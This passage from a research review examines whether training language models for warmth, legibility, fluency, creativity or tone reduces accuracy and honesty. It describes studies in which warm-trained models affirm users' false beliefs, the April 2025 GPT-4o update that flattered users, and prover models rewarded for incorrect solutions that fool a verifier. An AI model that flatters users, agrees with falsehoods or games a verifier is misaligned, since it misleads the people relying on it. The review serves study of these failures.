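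The instructions given to a judge can greatly change how much length affects its ratings. In the WorldPM study, reward models of different sizes each chose the best of 256 answers to every prompt, which two benchmarks then rated. On AlpacaEval, where the judge's instructions are to pick the best answer from a human perspective, scores closely followed length. The 72-billion-parameter reward model looked hardly better than the 7-billion one until the researchers applied the benchmark's correction for length. On Arena Hard, where the instructions are to value concise answers and to reason before deciding, the larger model was clearly ahead with or without a correction.

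Correcting for length leaves other biases in place, and a reward model's good benchmark score doesn't show what training with it will do. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same change to a reward model can improve one policy and harm another, even with identical results on any benchmark of fixed answers. This is because policies start from different models and produce different answers. They recommend testing answers from the trained policy and tracking qualities the correction didn't target, including confidence. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all the evidence needed.

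A single test can also miss a drop in accuracy. In the length-penalty runs, accuracy fell on TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answers, but not on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

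## Does warmth cost accuracy?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, trained five language models to sound warmer, and all five made more factual mistakes afterwards. *Nature* published their study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in April 2026.

### How the models became warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, which includes seeming friendly, sociable and trustworthy. They took 1,617 conversations from about 100,000 that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. The selection was spread evenly over six kinds of request, including factual questions, requests for advice and requests the model had refused. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 responses in these conversations to be warmer.

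The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the rewrites to train 2024 versions of Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. They compared each original model with the version trained on the data twice, since further training added little warmth. To measure warmth, they compared the probability that GPT-2, a small model, assigns to an answer after phrases like "My friend said" with the probability it assigns after phrases like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' answers warmer.

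GPT-4o may have changed some claims along with the tone, as any rewriting method might. The instructions in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), required GPT-4o to preserve all factual details, but also to validate users' feelings and provide "sincere reassurance", which can easily add a claim. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals. Even if they found nothing wrong, up to about 6% of all rewrites, or more than 200 responses, could still have changed the content.

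### From 7 points to "10 to 30"

The researchers tested the models on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, which they reworded as everyday queries), plus all 125 disinformation prompts from the MASK benchmark. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation prompts and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The University of Oxford press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, an original model explained that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm version replied that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents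 support the idea.

The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed an emotion, some concerned the user's relationship with the model or the stakes, and some stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The table gives the average gap in error rates between the warm and original models.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
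|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| A remark about the relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| A remark about what was at stake | 7.42 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

None of these averages is close to 30, and the average for the question alone is below 10. But the abstract gives the increase as "+10 to +30 percentage points", and the main text doesn't show how the researchers arrived at that range. It probably reflects larger increases for particular models, question sets and kinds of message. The University of Oxford press release repeats the range as its main finding, which makes the typical effect sound bigger than it was. The 7.43-point increase is the better figure for an ordinary question.

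Ibrahim and colleagues also report that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. Sycophancy doesn't explain the whole gap in errors on those questions, because warm models made more mistakes even when the user stated no belief. In one analysis, the gap was 6.8 points when the message contained neither a false belief nor an emotion and 12.1 points when it contained both, so adding both accounts for about 5 of the 12 points.

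### Checking other explanations

To check whether fine-tuning had damaged the models in ways unrelated to tone, the researchers also ran MMLU and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only these tests would have missed the problem in most of the models, as in the length-penalty runs.

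Answer length explains little of the gap in error rates. Warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and longer answers tended to have slightly fewer errors. After the researchers adjusted for length, the warm models' error rate was still 6.99 percentage points higher.

In the most important control, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the responses rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. They were consistently lower than the warm models' error rates, and significantly so in 79% of the comparisons. This is good evidence that the conversations themselves didn't cause the warm models' loss of accuracy.

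The comparison between warm and cold training is weaker evidence about how much warmth itself harms accuracy. A cold style is probably closer to how these models already answered factual questions, so cold training may have changed them less. The comparison didn't control for how far each model drifted from the original. GPT-4o's cold version was also trained at a lower learning rate than its warm version, because cold training was less stable.

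The researchers also tried asking for warmth in the system prompt instead of training for it. Accuracy tended to fall here too, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. When users stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. So the problem doesn't depend entirely on fine-tuning.

### What training on warmth alone can show

Ibrahim and colleagues used no separate honesty or accuracy objective, so their result measures the side effect of training on style alone and gives little information about the Pareto front. The fine-tuning loss included the factual words in the rewritten responses, but it did not penalise false answers to new questions or agreement with mistaken users.

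The researchers suggest two possible remedies: training that rewards warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement of the kind a skilled therapist might give. They leave open whether either would work. In PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, Ibrahim said she doesn't think the takeaway is "warmth is bad".

The paper also argues that its methods resemble those of many companies that build companion and counselling apps. For these companies, the side effect on accuracy may be what matters. A large developer that already trains on many objectives could see a smaller effect, or the same problem if its accuracy reward has too little influence.

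### Is it the warmth or the fine-tuning?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged the Oxford conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They argue that most of the drop in accuracy comes from a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. Long, chatty conversations, whatever their tone, prepare a model poorly for short factual questions.

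To test this, they built a larger version of the Oxford dataset, with 15,870 conversations. They trained two versions of each of three 8-billion-parameter models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, one on the original responses and one on warm rewrites of them. If warmth causes the errors, the versions trained on the warm rewrites should do worse.

They also built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, partly using the tests' training questions. One version had warm answers throughout, while the other matched the tone to the task, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones for mistaken users, professional ones for medicine and warm ones for emotional support. Each cell in the table gives the changes for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, in that order. Accuracy is the average change on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and both accuracy and honesty are in percentage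 points. The empathy scores come from CounselBench, where a judge model rates answers to mental-health questions from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Accuracy | Honesty on MASK | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, original wording | −4.3, −5.7, −9.0 | −16, +32, −26 | −0.22, −0.91, −0.36 |
| Conversations, warm rewrites | −6.0, −6.3, −5.3 | −8, +34, −11 | +0.81, +0.05, +0.94 |
| Test-like examples, warm answers | 0.0, −1.0, −0.7 | −23, −9, −13 | +0.14, −0.39, +0.09 |
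| Test-like examples, tone matched to task | −2.0, −1.0, −2.7 | −8, +20, −6 | +0.10, −0.26, +0.03 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original wording and 5.9 points with the warm rewrites. Both drops are close to the 7.43 points in the Oxford study. On these models, fine-tuning on the conversations lowered accuracy, and warmth had no clear additional effect.

This seems to contradict Oxford's cold models, which kept their accuracy after training on the same kind of conversations. Shi and colleagues' main text doesn't discuss the cold models, but both results could be right. The two studies share only one model, Llama-8b, and Oxford made cold versions only of its larger models. Llama-8b was also the one model that lost general knowledge in Oxford's own tests. Shi and colleagues also trained on about five times as much conversation, counting repeats, at twice the learning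 rate that Oxford used for its open models. Heavier training on small models could easily cause a general loss of accuracy that hides any effect of warmth.

The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA, and required an exact match on TriviaQA. The Oxford study used free-form answers, which give a model more room to soften or blur a correction. Running a plain-wording control on the Oxford models, with the Oxford study's scoring method, would help a lot to settle the disagreement.

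### Warmth can lower honesty while accuracy holds

The test-like examples offer some support for Shi and colleagues' argument. Accuracy barely changed after training on them, even though all the answers were warm. The examples included correct answers to questions much like the test questions, so in effect they trained for accuracy as well as tone. But the models gained much less empathy on CounselBench than they had from warm conversations, and Qwen lost some, though the researchers' other empathy measures mostly rose. Accuracy may have stayed steady partly because the models became only slightly warmer.

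The honesty results are harder to reconcile with the paper's title. Training on warm answers lowered MASK scores in all three models, by 23 points in Llama. With only 125 examples, the 9-point fall in Qwen could be chance, but the larger falls are harder to dismiss as chance. The version with matched tones, trained on the same prompts, scored 7 to 29 points higher than the warm version.

The comparison included no version with plain answers throughout, so it can't separate the effect of warm wording from the benefit of firm corrections. It is still evidence that applying warmth everywhere can make a model less honest under pressure, even when it answers factual questions just as well. A mismatch with the test questions can't easily explain the loss of honesty, since accuracy on those questions barely changed.

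Shi and colleagues also tested the Llama and DeepSeek models with emotional sentences placed before or after the test questions. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, these sentences lowered scores by an average of about 1 point for the original models and about 2 for the versions trained on warm test-like answers. The gap between the two widened slightly, much as it did for emotions in general in the Oxford study. But the same sentences raised honesty on MASK in every model tested.

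### Attempts to get both

Very few experiments have trained for warmth and accuracy together. Shi and colleagues report one preliminary run in an appendix. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using

reward = empathy + 0.5 · quality − 0.001 · (tokens beyond 768)

where the length penalty applies only to answers above 768 tokens. A judge model scored both empathy and quality. The empathy score on CounselBench rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while TriviaQA accuracy and MASK honesty each fell by about 6 points. TruthfulQA didn't change and MedQA rose by 2 points.

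This training objective was a weighted sum of style and content, but the content part was weak. The quality score mixed accuracy with clarity, efficiency, objectivity and usefulness, and the judge had no reference answers to check against. The training prompts were emotional messages, which probably left little room for factual errors. One run at one weight can't show the full trade-off between style and content. A stronger check on facts might have prevented the losses in accuracy.

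Prompting is a way to look for combinations of warmth and accuracy without further training. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama-8b several system prompts, starting from one that forbade emotional language. The Oxford warmth prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's empathy score from 3.67 to 4.34 but lowered its TriviaQA accuracy from 73% to 62%. A prompt that put accuracy first and warmth second raised empathy only to 3.79 but kept TriviaQA accuracy at 73%. It also raised honesty on MASK from 12% to 66%, while the mathematics score fell by 3 points.

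On Llama-8b, the accuracy-first prompt raised empathy from 3.47 to 3.78, honesty from 50% to 85% and TruthfulQA accuracy from 74% to 80%. So these models could become a little warmer with almost no loss of accuracy when the prompt also asked for accuracy. The much warmer Oxford prompt raised Llama's empathy score to 4.67 but lowered its MedQA accuracy from 55% to 43%. Both models still sided with users' stated opinions most of the time under every prompt. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of agreeable personas in 13 open models, similarly recommends telling a supportive persona to prioritise accuracy. In that study, the link between agreeableness and sycophancy varied a lot from one model to another.

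Warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate, perhaps partly because models represent them similarly. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, studied this by steering, which means shifting a model's internal activations in a direction that represents a trait. When they steered their main model, Llama 2 7B Chat (2023), away from sycophancy, its sycophancy score fell from 85 to 46 and its warmth score fell from 61.5 to 26.5.

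Adding an ordinary push towards warmth brought the warmth score back only to 30. When the researchers first adjusted the two directions so that moving the model along one no longer moved it along the other, warmth reached 43, with sycophancy at 51.5, the same as with the ordinary method. Some of the conflict therefore came from combining the two changes crudely. The researchers think part of the remaining loss is intrinsic, though a better method might recover more of it.

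In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic, and found the critical ones least warm. But more validation didn't keep making replies seem warmer, except in relationship conflicts, where warmth rose again at the most sycophantic level. A developer might therefore get most of the perceived warmth without training the model to agree with everything.

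*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes GRPO rewards that could supply the missing content objective. They favour holding a position under pressure and following the evidence, and penalise flattery and hedging. There is no reward for warmth, and a developer who added one would need to be careful with the penalty on hedging, since an honest answer sometimes has to express doubt.

### Sycophancy without training for warmth

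A model can also become sycophantic without being trained to be warm. In the open model OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces this to the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers. When the model that wrote the preferred answers was more sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected answers, the trained model tended to become more sycophantic too, even if the prompts had nothing to do with agreeing with a user.

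Researchers then trained 15 more models, using different pairs of models to write the answers. The ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two answer-writing models strongly predicted the result. A developer who checks each preference pair for flattery could miss this effect, because it can occur even if no individual answer is flattering.

Other training goals can also make a model more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 40 GRPO runs, each of which emphasised or suppressed one of 20 values. Emphasising a value raised average sycophancy for every value except mentorship, and suppressing a value lowered it for all 20. The individual effects are uncertain, since 38 of the 40 confidence intervals overlapped the baseline's, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If a model becomes more sycophantic after a change that includes warmth training,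 the warmth training isn't necessarily the cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This caution applies to the best-documented case in a deployed product, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

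OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on many reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update that made its model more sycophantic added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

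OpenAI's account fits the distinction between nominal and effective weights. But the company doesn't say whether it changed the primary reward's nominal weight, and it hasn't published the weights, the spread and correlation of the rewards, or a comparison of versions trained with and without the user ratings. Its early assessment deserves some credence because the people who made it could see the training data, but nobody outside the company can check it.

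The episode also does not show that warmth makes a model less accurate. Users may give high ratings for warmth, agreement, good formatting or a correct answer, and OpenAI gives no figures for factual errors before and after the update. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that the trade-off they report between warmth and accuracy already affects deployed systems. It better supports the narrower claim that adding a reward for user approval to an existing set of rewards can increase sycophancy.

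The evidence that testing failed is stronger, because OpenAI describes its own decisions. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update anyway. The trial users' approval was a poor safeguard because the new reward was based on the same kind of judgement.

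OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give expert testers more influence and block future launches over problems with personality or honesty. These measures would help it catch a bad combination of rewards before release. OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether it stopped using thumbs-up ratings as a reward, or how it would set their weight if it kept them.

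## Do polish, fluency and readability cost accuracy or instruction-following?

Warmth may be an unusually risky style to train because people often mistake agreement for kindness. Clear explanations, fresh wording and fluent sentences have no such obvious link to falsehood. When researchers have trained models for these styles, the measured loss of accuracy has ranged from almost none to large, depending heavily on the training setup.

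### Readability against correctness

Training for correct answers can make a model's writing worse. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several approaches to each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on solutions from less heavily trained models.

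The team then also trained for legibility, which here means that a reader can check a solution and spot its mistakes. They added a much smaller model, the verifier, which scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The larger model, the prover, has two roles. In one it is trained to write correct solutions that score well, and in the other to write incorrect solutions that fool the verifier. The verifier's next round of training includes these incorrect solutions, so it becomes harder to fool.

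Let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for solutions to the same problem. In the helpful role, the reward is

- v, if the solution is correct and v is above zero
- −v, if the solution is wrong and v is above zero
- −1, if v is zero or below

A wrong solution with a v of 0.5 therefore gets −0.5, while a correct solution that the verifier rates as slightly unconvincing gets −1. Kirchner and colleagues chose this ordering because it made training work better. When they tried a reward that put correctness first by giving every wrong solution the same low score, the verifier improved less steadily, though they may not have found the best settings for that version.

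By the end of training, contractors could check the helpful solutions just as well as they could check the starting model's. The model's accuracy had also improved, but only by about half as much as when training rewarded correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". Part of it may come from the reward used for the helpful solutions, which punishes some correct solutions more than wrong ones.

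In another experiment, the prover's reward was only the verifier's score. The researchers kept training until fewer than 20% of the answers were correct, then used the results to improve the verifier and started again. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, and some of the larger ones were not exploited at any point in the run. Even a score designed to predict correctness was a poor substitute for a correctness reward until the verifier had been trained on many attempts to fool it.

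### Separating the solution from the explanation

The legibility tax may not be a real trade-off. Kirchner and colleagues had one model work out the answer and explain it in the same text, but suggested that a second model could write the explanation. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, using Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions to convince a verifier while keeping the same final answer.

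The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time when it rewrote the solutions, so accuracy barely fell, to 56.9%. A single model trained for both goals got only 22.3% right.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separation. The single model could not reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its poor accuracy. Translation generally made the solutions shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on human readers, so we don't know whether people could check them more reliably.

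Kim and Lee's reward penalizes the translator for making the solver's wrong answers convincing, but it also gives a fixed penalty of −2 to any translation that the verifier finds less convincing than average. With four translations per problem, the penalty for making a wrong answer more convincing than average can't exceed about 1.73, so a translation of a wrong answer always gets a higher reward for being slightly more convincing than average than for being less convincing. A developer who used a translator to polish medical advice would need a different reward, because the fluent version of a wrong dose should not be more persuasive than the original.

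### GPT-5.2's writing

A deployed model's writing can also become harder to read when its developer concentrates on other abilities. At a developer event in January 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to complaints that GPT-5.2 wrote less readably than the older GPT-4.5. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had limited bandwidth and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. He hoped that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

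Altman blamed neglect and did not claim that the training signals for reasoning and writing conflicted. If he is right, more work on writing could have prevented the decline without making the model worse at coding. But an executive's explanation doesn't rule out the kind of conflict that Kirchner and colleagues found, where the correctness reward itself led to unreadable text. To distinguish neglect from a conflict, OpenAI would have to repeat the training run with a writing objective added and see whether reasoning suffered.

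### Removing stock phrases

Language models overuse certain words and phrases, and readers have learned to recognise them. In stories by Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google, the name "Elara" appears about 85,000 times as often as in human writing, as Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, found. Their training method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), works on the first token of an unwanted phrase. If a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model is about to write "Elara", training lowers that token's score and raises the scores of several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". The loss is

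L = L_pref + λ_target · L_target + λ_rest · L_rest

L_pref falls as the alternatives' scores rise above the unwanted token's, and an alternative stops contributing to the loss once it leads by a set margin. L_target penalizes moving the scores of these tokens too far from their original values, and L_rest penalizes moving the score of any other token. The sum contains one style objective and two terms that limit drift, but no content objective.

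Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO, using the same preference pairs and lists of 2,000 to 8,000 unwanted patterns. The table gives their results for Gemma-3-12B. The MMLU and GSM8K scores are percentages of correct answers, and judge models scored the writing out of 100.

| Training | Patterns on the list | Reduction in unwanted patterns | MMLU | GSM8K | Writing quality | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
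| None | – | – | 59.0 | 88.8 | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 55.9 | 87.6 | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 56.5 | 88.0 | 67.3 | 49.4 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 59.2 | 88.9 | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 54.1 | 84.7 | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 54.9 | 86.1 | 58.2 | 34.8 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 57.1 | 86.4 | 54.6 | 26.9 |

FTPO removed more of the unwanted patterns than DPO did and lowered scores less on every test. The abstract's claim that FTPO maintains or improves performance is slightly overstated, since MMLU fell by 3.1 points with the shortest list of patterns. With the longest list, neither MMLU nor GSM8K scores fell. Mistral-Small and Llama-3.3-70B also lost less than one percentage point on both benchmarks, although FTPO removed only 66% of the patterns on Llama.

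A further experiment varied λ_target, the weight on keeping the chosen and unwanted tokens near their original scores. At zero, training removed 95% of the unwanted patterns, but writing quality fell from 67.8 to 39.7. At the default of 0.05, it removed 85% and quality stayed at 67.9. At 0.4, it removed only 56%, and quality rose only to 69.7. A small weight prevented nearly all the damage, and raising it further mainly reduced the style gain. DPO might also have done less harm with a higher β, which limits drift more strongly. When Paech and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 1, the damage shrank, but so did the reduction in unwanted patterns.

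The small effect makes sense, because a character's name can usually change without affecting the rest of the story. In factual writing, though, an overused word may be the accurate one. The benchmarks could also miss a loss of accuracy. Most of the warm models in the Oxford study did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K but made more factual mistakes when answering in their own words. Nobody has run that kind of test on the FTPO-trained models from *Antislop*, so the results support only the claim that removing stock phrases does little harm to multiple-choice knowledge and school mathematics.

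Paech and colleagues also offer a sampler that avoids stock phrases without any training. When an unwanted phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the start of the phrase, lowers the probability of its first token and tries again. The strength of this correction matters for instruction-following, because a user may ask for an essay on tapestries when "tapestry" is on the list. At a moderate setting, the sampler removed about 90% of unwanted phrases in ordinary stories but still allowed them when a prompt explicitly asked for them. The main drawback is speed, which fell by 69% to 96% in tests with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 patterns.

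### Creative writing

Creative writing needs a reward for quality, which a list of banned phrases can't provide and existing reward models may provide poorly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced a test with 1,800 pairs of texts, in English and Chinese, across eight genres. Both texts in each pair are grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length, so a reward model has to recognise the better writing. Reward models that reach 95% accuracy on a benchmark of errors, safety and instruction-following scored 42 percentage points lower on this test, close to chance. Models that reasoned before giving a verdict did considerably better.

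This result affects how to interpret studies that combine creativity with "quality". If a general reward model mainly detects errors, including it may do more to protect content than to improve the prose.

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, used such a model as one of four scores. They took pairs in which human raters had found one answer more creative, and multiplied the DPO loss for each pair by a weighted sum:

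L = −( λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality ) · log σ(m)

Each score describes the preferred answer and lies between 0 and 1, and m is the usual quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. The weights determine how much each pair counts, rather than combining separate losses. If the weights are positive, a low score for quality can weaken a preference but never reverse it. With weights of 0.5 each on novelty and quality, a preferred answer that scores 0.9 for novelty and 0.1 for quality counts as much as one with the scores swapped.

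Ismayilzada and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Mistral models on about 42,000 pairs. They report that the models' answers became more novel, diverse and surprising while staying high in quality. Their tasks included poems, metaphors and unusual uses for objects, where factual errors matter little. The surprise score could cause trouble elsewhere, because it is higher for text to which another language model assigns a low probability. In a medical article, for example, a false statement will often score higher than a true one.

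*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports gains in both diversity and reward on creative tasks, whereas standard preference training raised reward but reduced diversity. A setting in the method controls the balance between the two. These results suggest that diversity and general quality need not conflict, at least when researchers build both into the choice of training pairs or the loss.

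Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, are more doubtful about training a model directly for creativity. They argue that rewarding a successful answer makes the model more likely to repeat it, which works against novelty. One of their comparison methods used GRPO and multiplied each answer's quality by its average distance from the other answers in the group. Training on more samples could even worsen a direct method's results.

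Their own method leaves the answering model unchanged and uses GRPO to train a second model, which writes a short text for each prompt to encourage a creative answer. The second model's reward depends on the answers its text leads to. Out of 64 answers per prompt, an average of 22.8 were new, good and distinct from one another, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for the two methods that trained the answering model directly. The same guidance made the answers of four commercial models much more varied and slightly better. Like Kim and Lee's translator, this method moves the style work into a separate model, so the developer has to run two models.

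The headline results of other training studies measure writing quality, so they don't show whether the models became less accurate or worse at following detailed instructions. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) reports a 58.9% win rate for stories after reinforcement learning with a reward model that explains its judgements. In *Writing-RL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 84.5 on three writing benchmarks when its training examples were chosen adaptively and 83.1 with a fixed curriculum. Instruction-following did get worse in *RLMR* (2025), where training on a writing reward alone raised the writing score from 6.14 to 6.35 but cut the score on ComplexBench, a test of complex instructions, from 74.8% to 68.4%.

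### Tone, formality and changed facts

Poems and stories make few factual claims, so they are a poor test of whether accuracy is lost. De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) looked at facts more directly in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B to continue short pieces of text in two styles at once, such as positive and formal. A classifier scored each style, and the reward combined the two scores. Training included a KL penalty but did not reward factual accuracy.

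The method of combining the classifiers' scores affected both style and fluency. Adding the classifiers' probabilities made 38.5% of the continuations both negative and informal, only slightly more than the 34.1% before training. Adding their raw scores raised the share to 52.7% but made the text much less fluent. Changing the weights during training according to the size of each classifier's gradient worked best. It produced both styles in 60.3% of continuations, and the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is under a language model, was about a third of that with raw scores. Achieving both styles therefore did not require the loss of fluency seen with raw scores.

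With changing weights, the share of continuations that were both positive and formal rose from 35% to 70%, and the share that were both negative and formal rose from 7% to 37.5%. The second share was still low, perhaps because negative, formal writing is rare in ordinary text and the KL penalty discourages rare text.

To check whether style training changed the content, the researchers examined 60 continuations of the opening words of Wikipedia articles. The original model made a true claim in 30% of them and a false one in 35%. The style-trained models changed 11.7% of the true claims and 65% of the false ones. For example, the original model placed a city called Dwight in Illinois, while the negative, formal version placed it in Michigan and the positive, informal version placed it in Iowa.

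These percentages don't measure a fall in accuracy. A changed claim can still be true, and changing a false claim may correct it or replace it with another falsehood. A model that doesn't know where someone was born may also invent a different birthplace each time it writes, even without further training. To allow for this, the researchers would have needed to sample the original model twice and count how often its claims changed.

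The figure for true claims is closer to a measure of harm, but it is based on only about 18 claims. It is also hard to reproduce, because 11.7% of the true claims across four trained models would be 8.4 changes, which is not a whole number. The researchers may have counted the changes in some other way. The check is good evidence that rewards for tone and formality can change what a model asserts, but only weak evidence of how often they make it wrong.

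### A fluency reward beside a helpfulness reward

The obvious experiment is to add a fluency reward to a helpfulness reward and see whether helpfulness falls. A student course project tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the result is weak evidence. The students used a reward model to score helpfulness and a classifier to score fluency, with equal weight on each. Another model then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The version trained for both qualities won 52.0% of 400 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, while a version trained with DPO alone won 60.5%.

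The fluency reward may not have contributed to the difference, because the two versions also used different training methods and kinds of data, and the students didn't train a version on the helpfulness reward alone. Their combined reward measured how far an answer fell short of an ideal score, so it could never be positive. Each update therefore lowered the probability of the scored answer, though by less for good answers, which tends to make training noisy.

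The table brings together the studies that report both a style result and some measure of its cost.

| Study | Style | Content objective in training | Style result | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Legible mathematics | Correct answers | People checked solutions as well as the starting model's | About half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone |
| Kim and Lee | Legible mathematics, separate translator | Keeping the solver's answer | Shorter, more structured solutions; no human test | 0.1 points of accuracy |
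| Paech and colleagues, FTPO on Gemma | Fewer stock phrases | None, but strong limits on drift | 83% to 92% fewer | Up to 3.1 points on MMLU and 1.2 on GSM8K |
| Ismayilzada and colleagues | Creativity | General quality score | More novel, diverse and surprising answers | No reported loss of quality |
| Albalak and colleagues, separate model | Creativity | General quality score | 22.8 creative answers out of 64, against 16.4 and 7.6 for direct training | None in quality on four commercial models |
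| *RLMR*, writing reward alone | Writing quality | None | 6.14 to 6.35 | 6.4 points on ComplexBench |
| de Langis and colleagues | Tone and formality | None | Positive and formal text up from 35% to 70% | 11.7% of true claims changed, not necessarily to false ones |
| Student course project | Fluency | Helpfulness score | Not measured separately | 52.0% win rate, against 60.5% for DPO; weak evidence |

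## Alternatives to a fixed weighted sum

Several of these studies trained for style with a weak content objective or none. Adding a strong content objective to a weighted sum should help, but a high enough style score can still offset the penalty for a false claim.

### How style pays for a false claim

Suppose a fact-checker scores accuracy as the share of an answer's claims that are correct, a judge model scores polish from 0 to 1, and the developer gives accuracy three times the weight of polish. The plain paracetamol answer makes two claims, both correct, and scores 0.2 for polish. The polished answer makes five claims, of which only the daily limit of twelve is wrong, and scores 0.9. The totals are

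plain: 3 × 1.0 + 0.2 = 3.2

polished: 3 × 0.8 + 0.9 = 3.3

The polished but dangerous answer gets the higher reward. Raising the accuracy weight to 4 puts the plain answer ahead, 4.2 to 4.1. But if the polished answer adds five more correct claims, its accuracy rises to 0.9 and it leads again, 4.5 to 4.2. The plain answer then wins only if the accuracy weight is above 7, and longer polished answers would require an even higher weight.

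A very large accuracy weight comes close to putting accuracy first, but it also magnifies the fact-checker's mistakes. At a weight of 20, an answer loses 2 points, twice the full range of the polish score, if the fact-checker wrongly marks one in ten of its claims as false.

The problem is worst on questions where the policy rarely produces an answer that is both polished and correct, because such an answer would score higher than one that is only polished or only correct at any of these weights.

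### A floor on accuracy

Instead of deciding how much style a point of accuracy is worth, the developer can set a minimum level of accuracy and maximise style above it:

maximise  E[style] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),  subject to  E[accuracy] ≥ b

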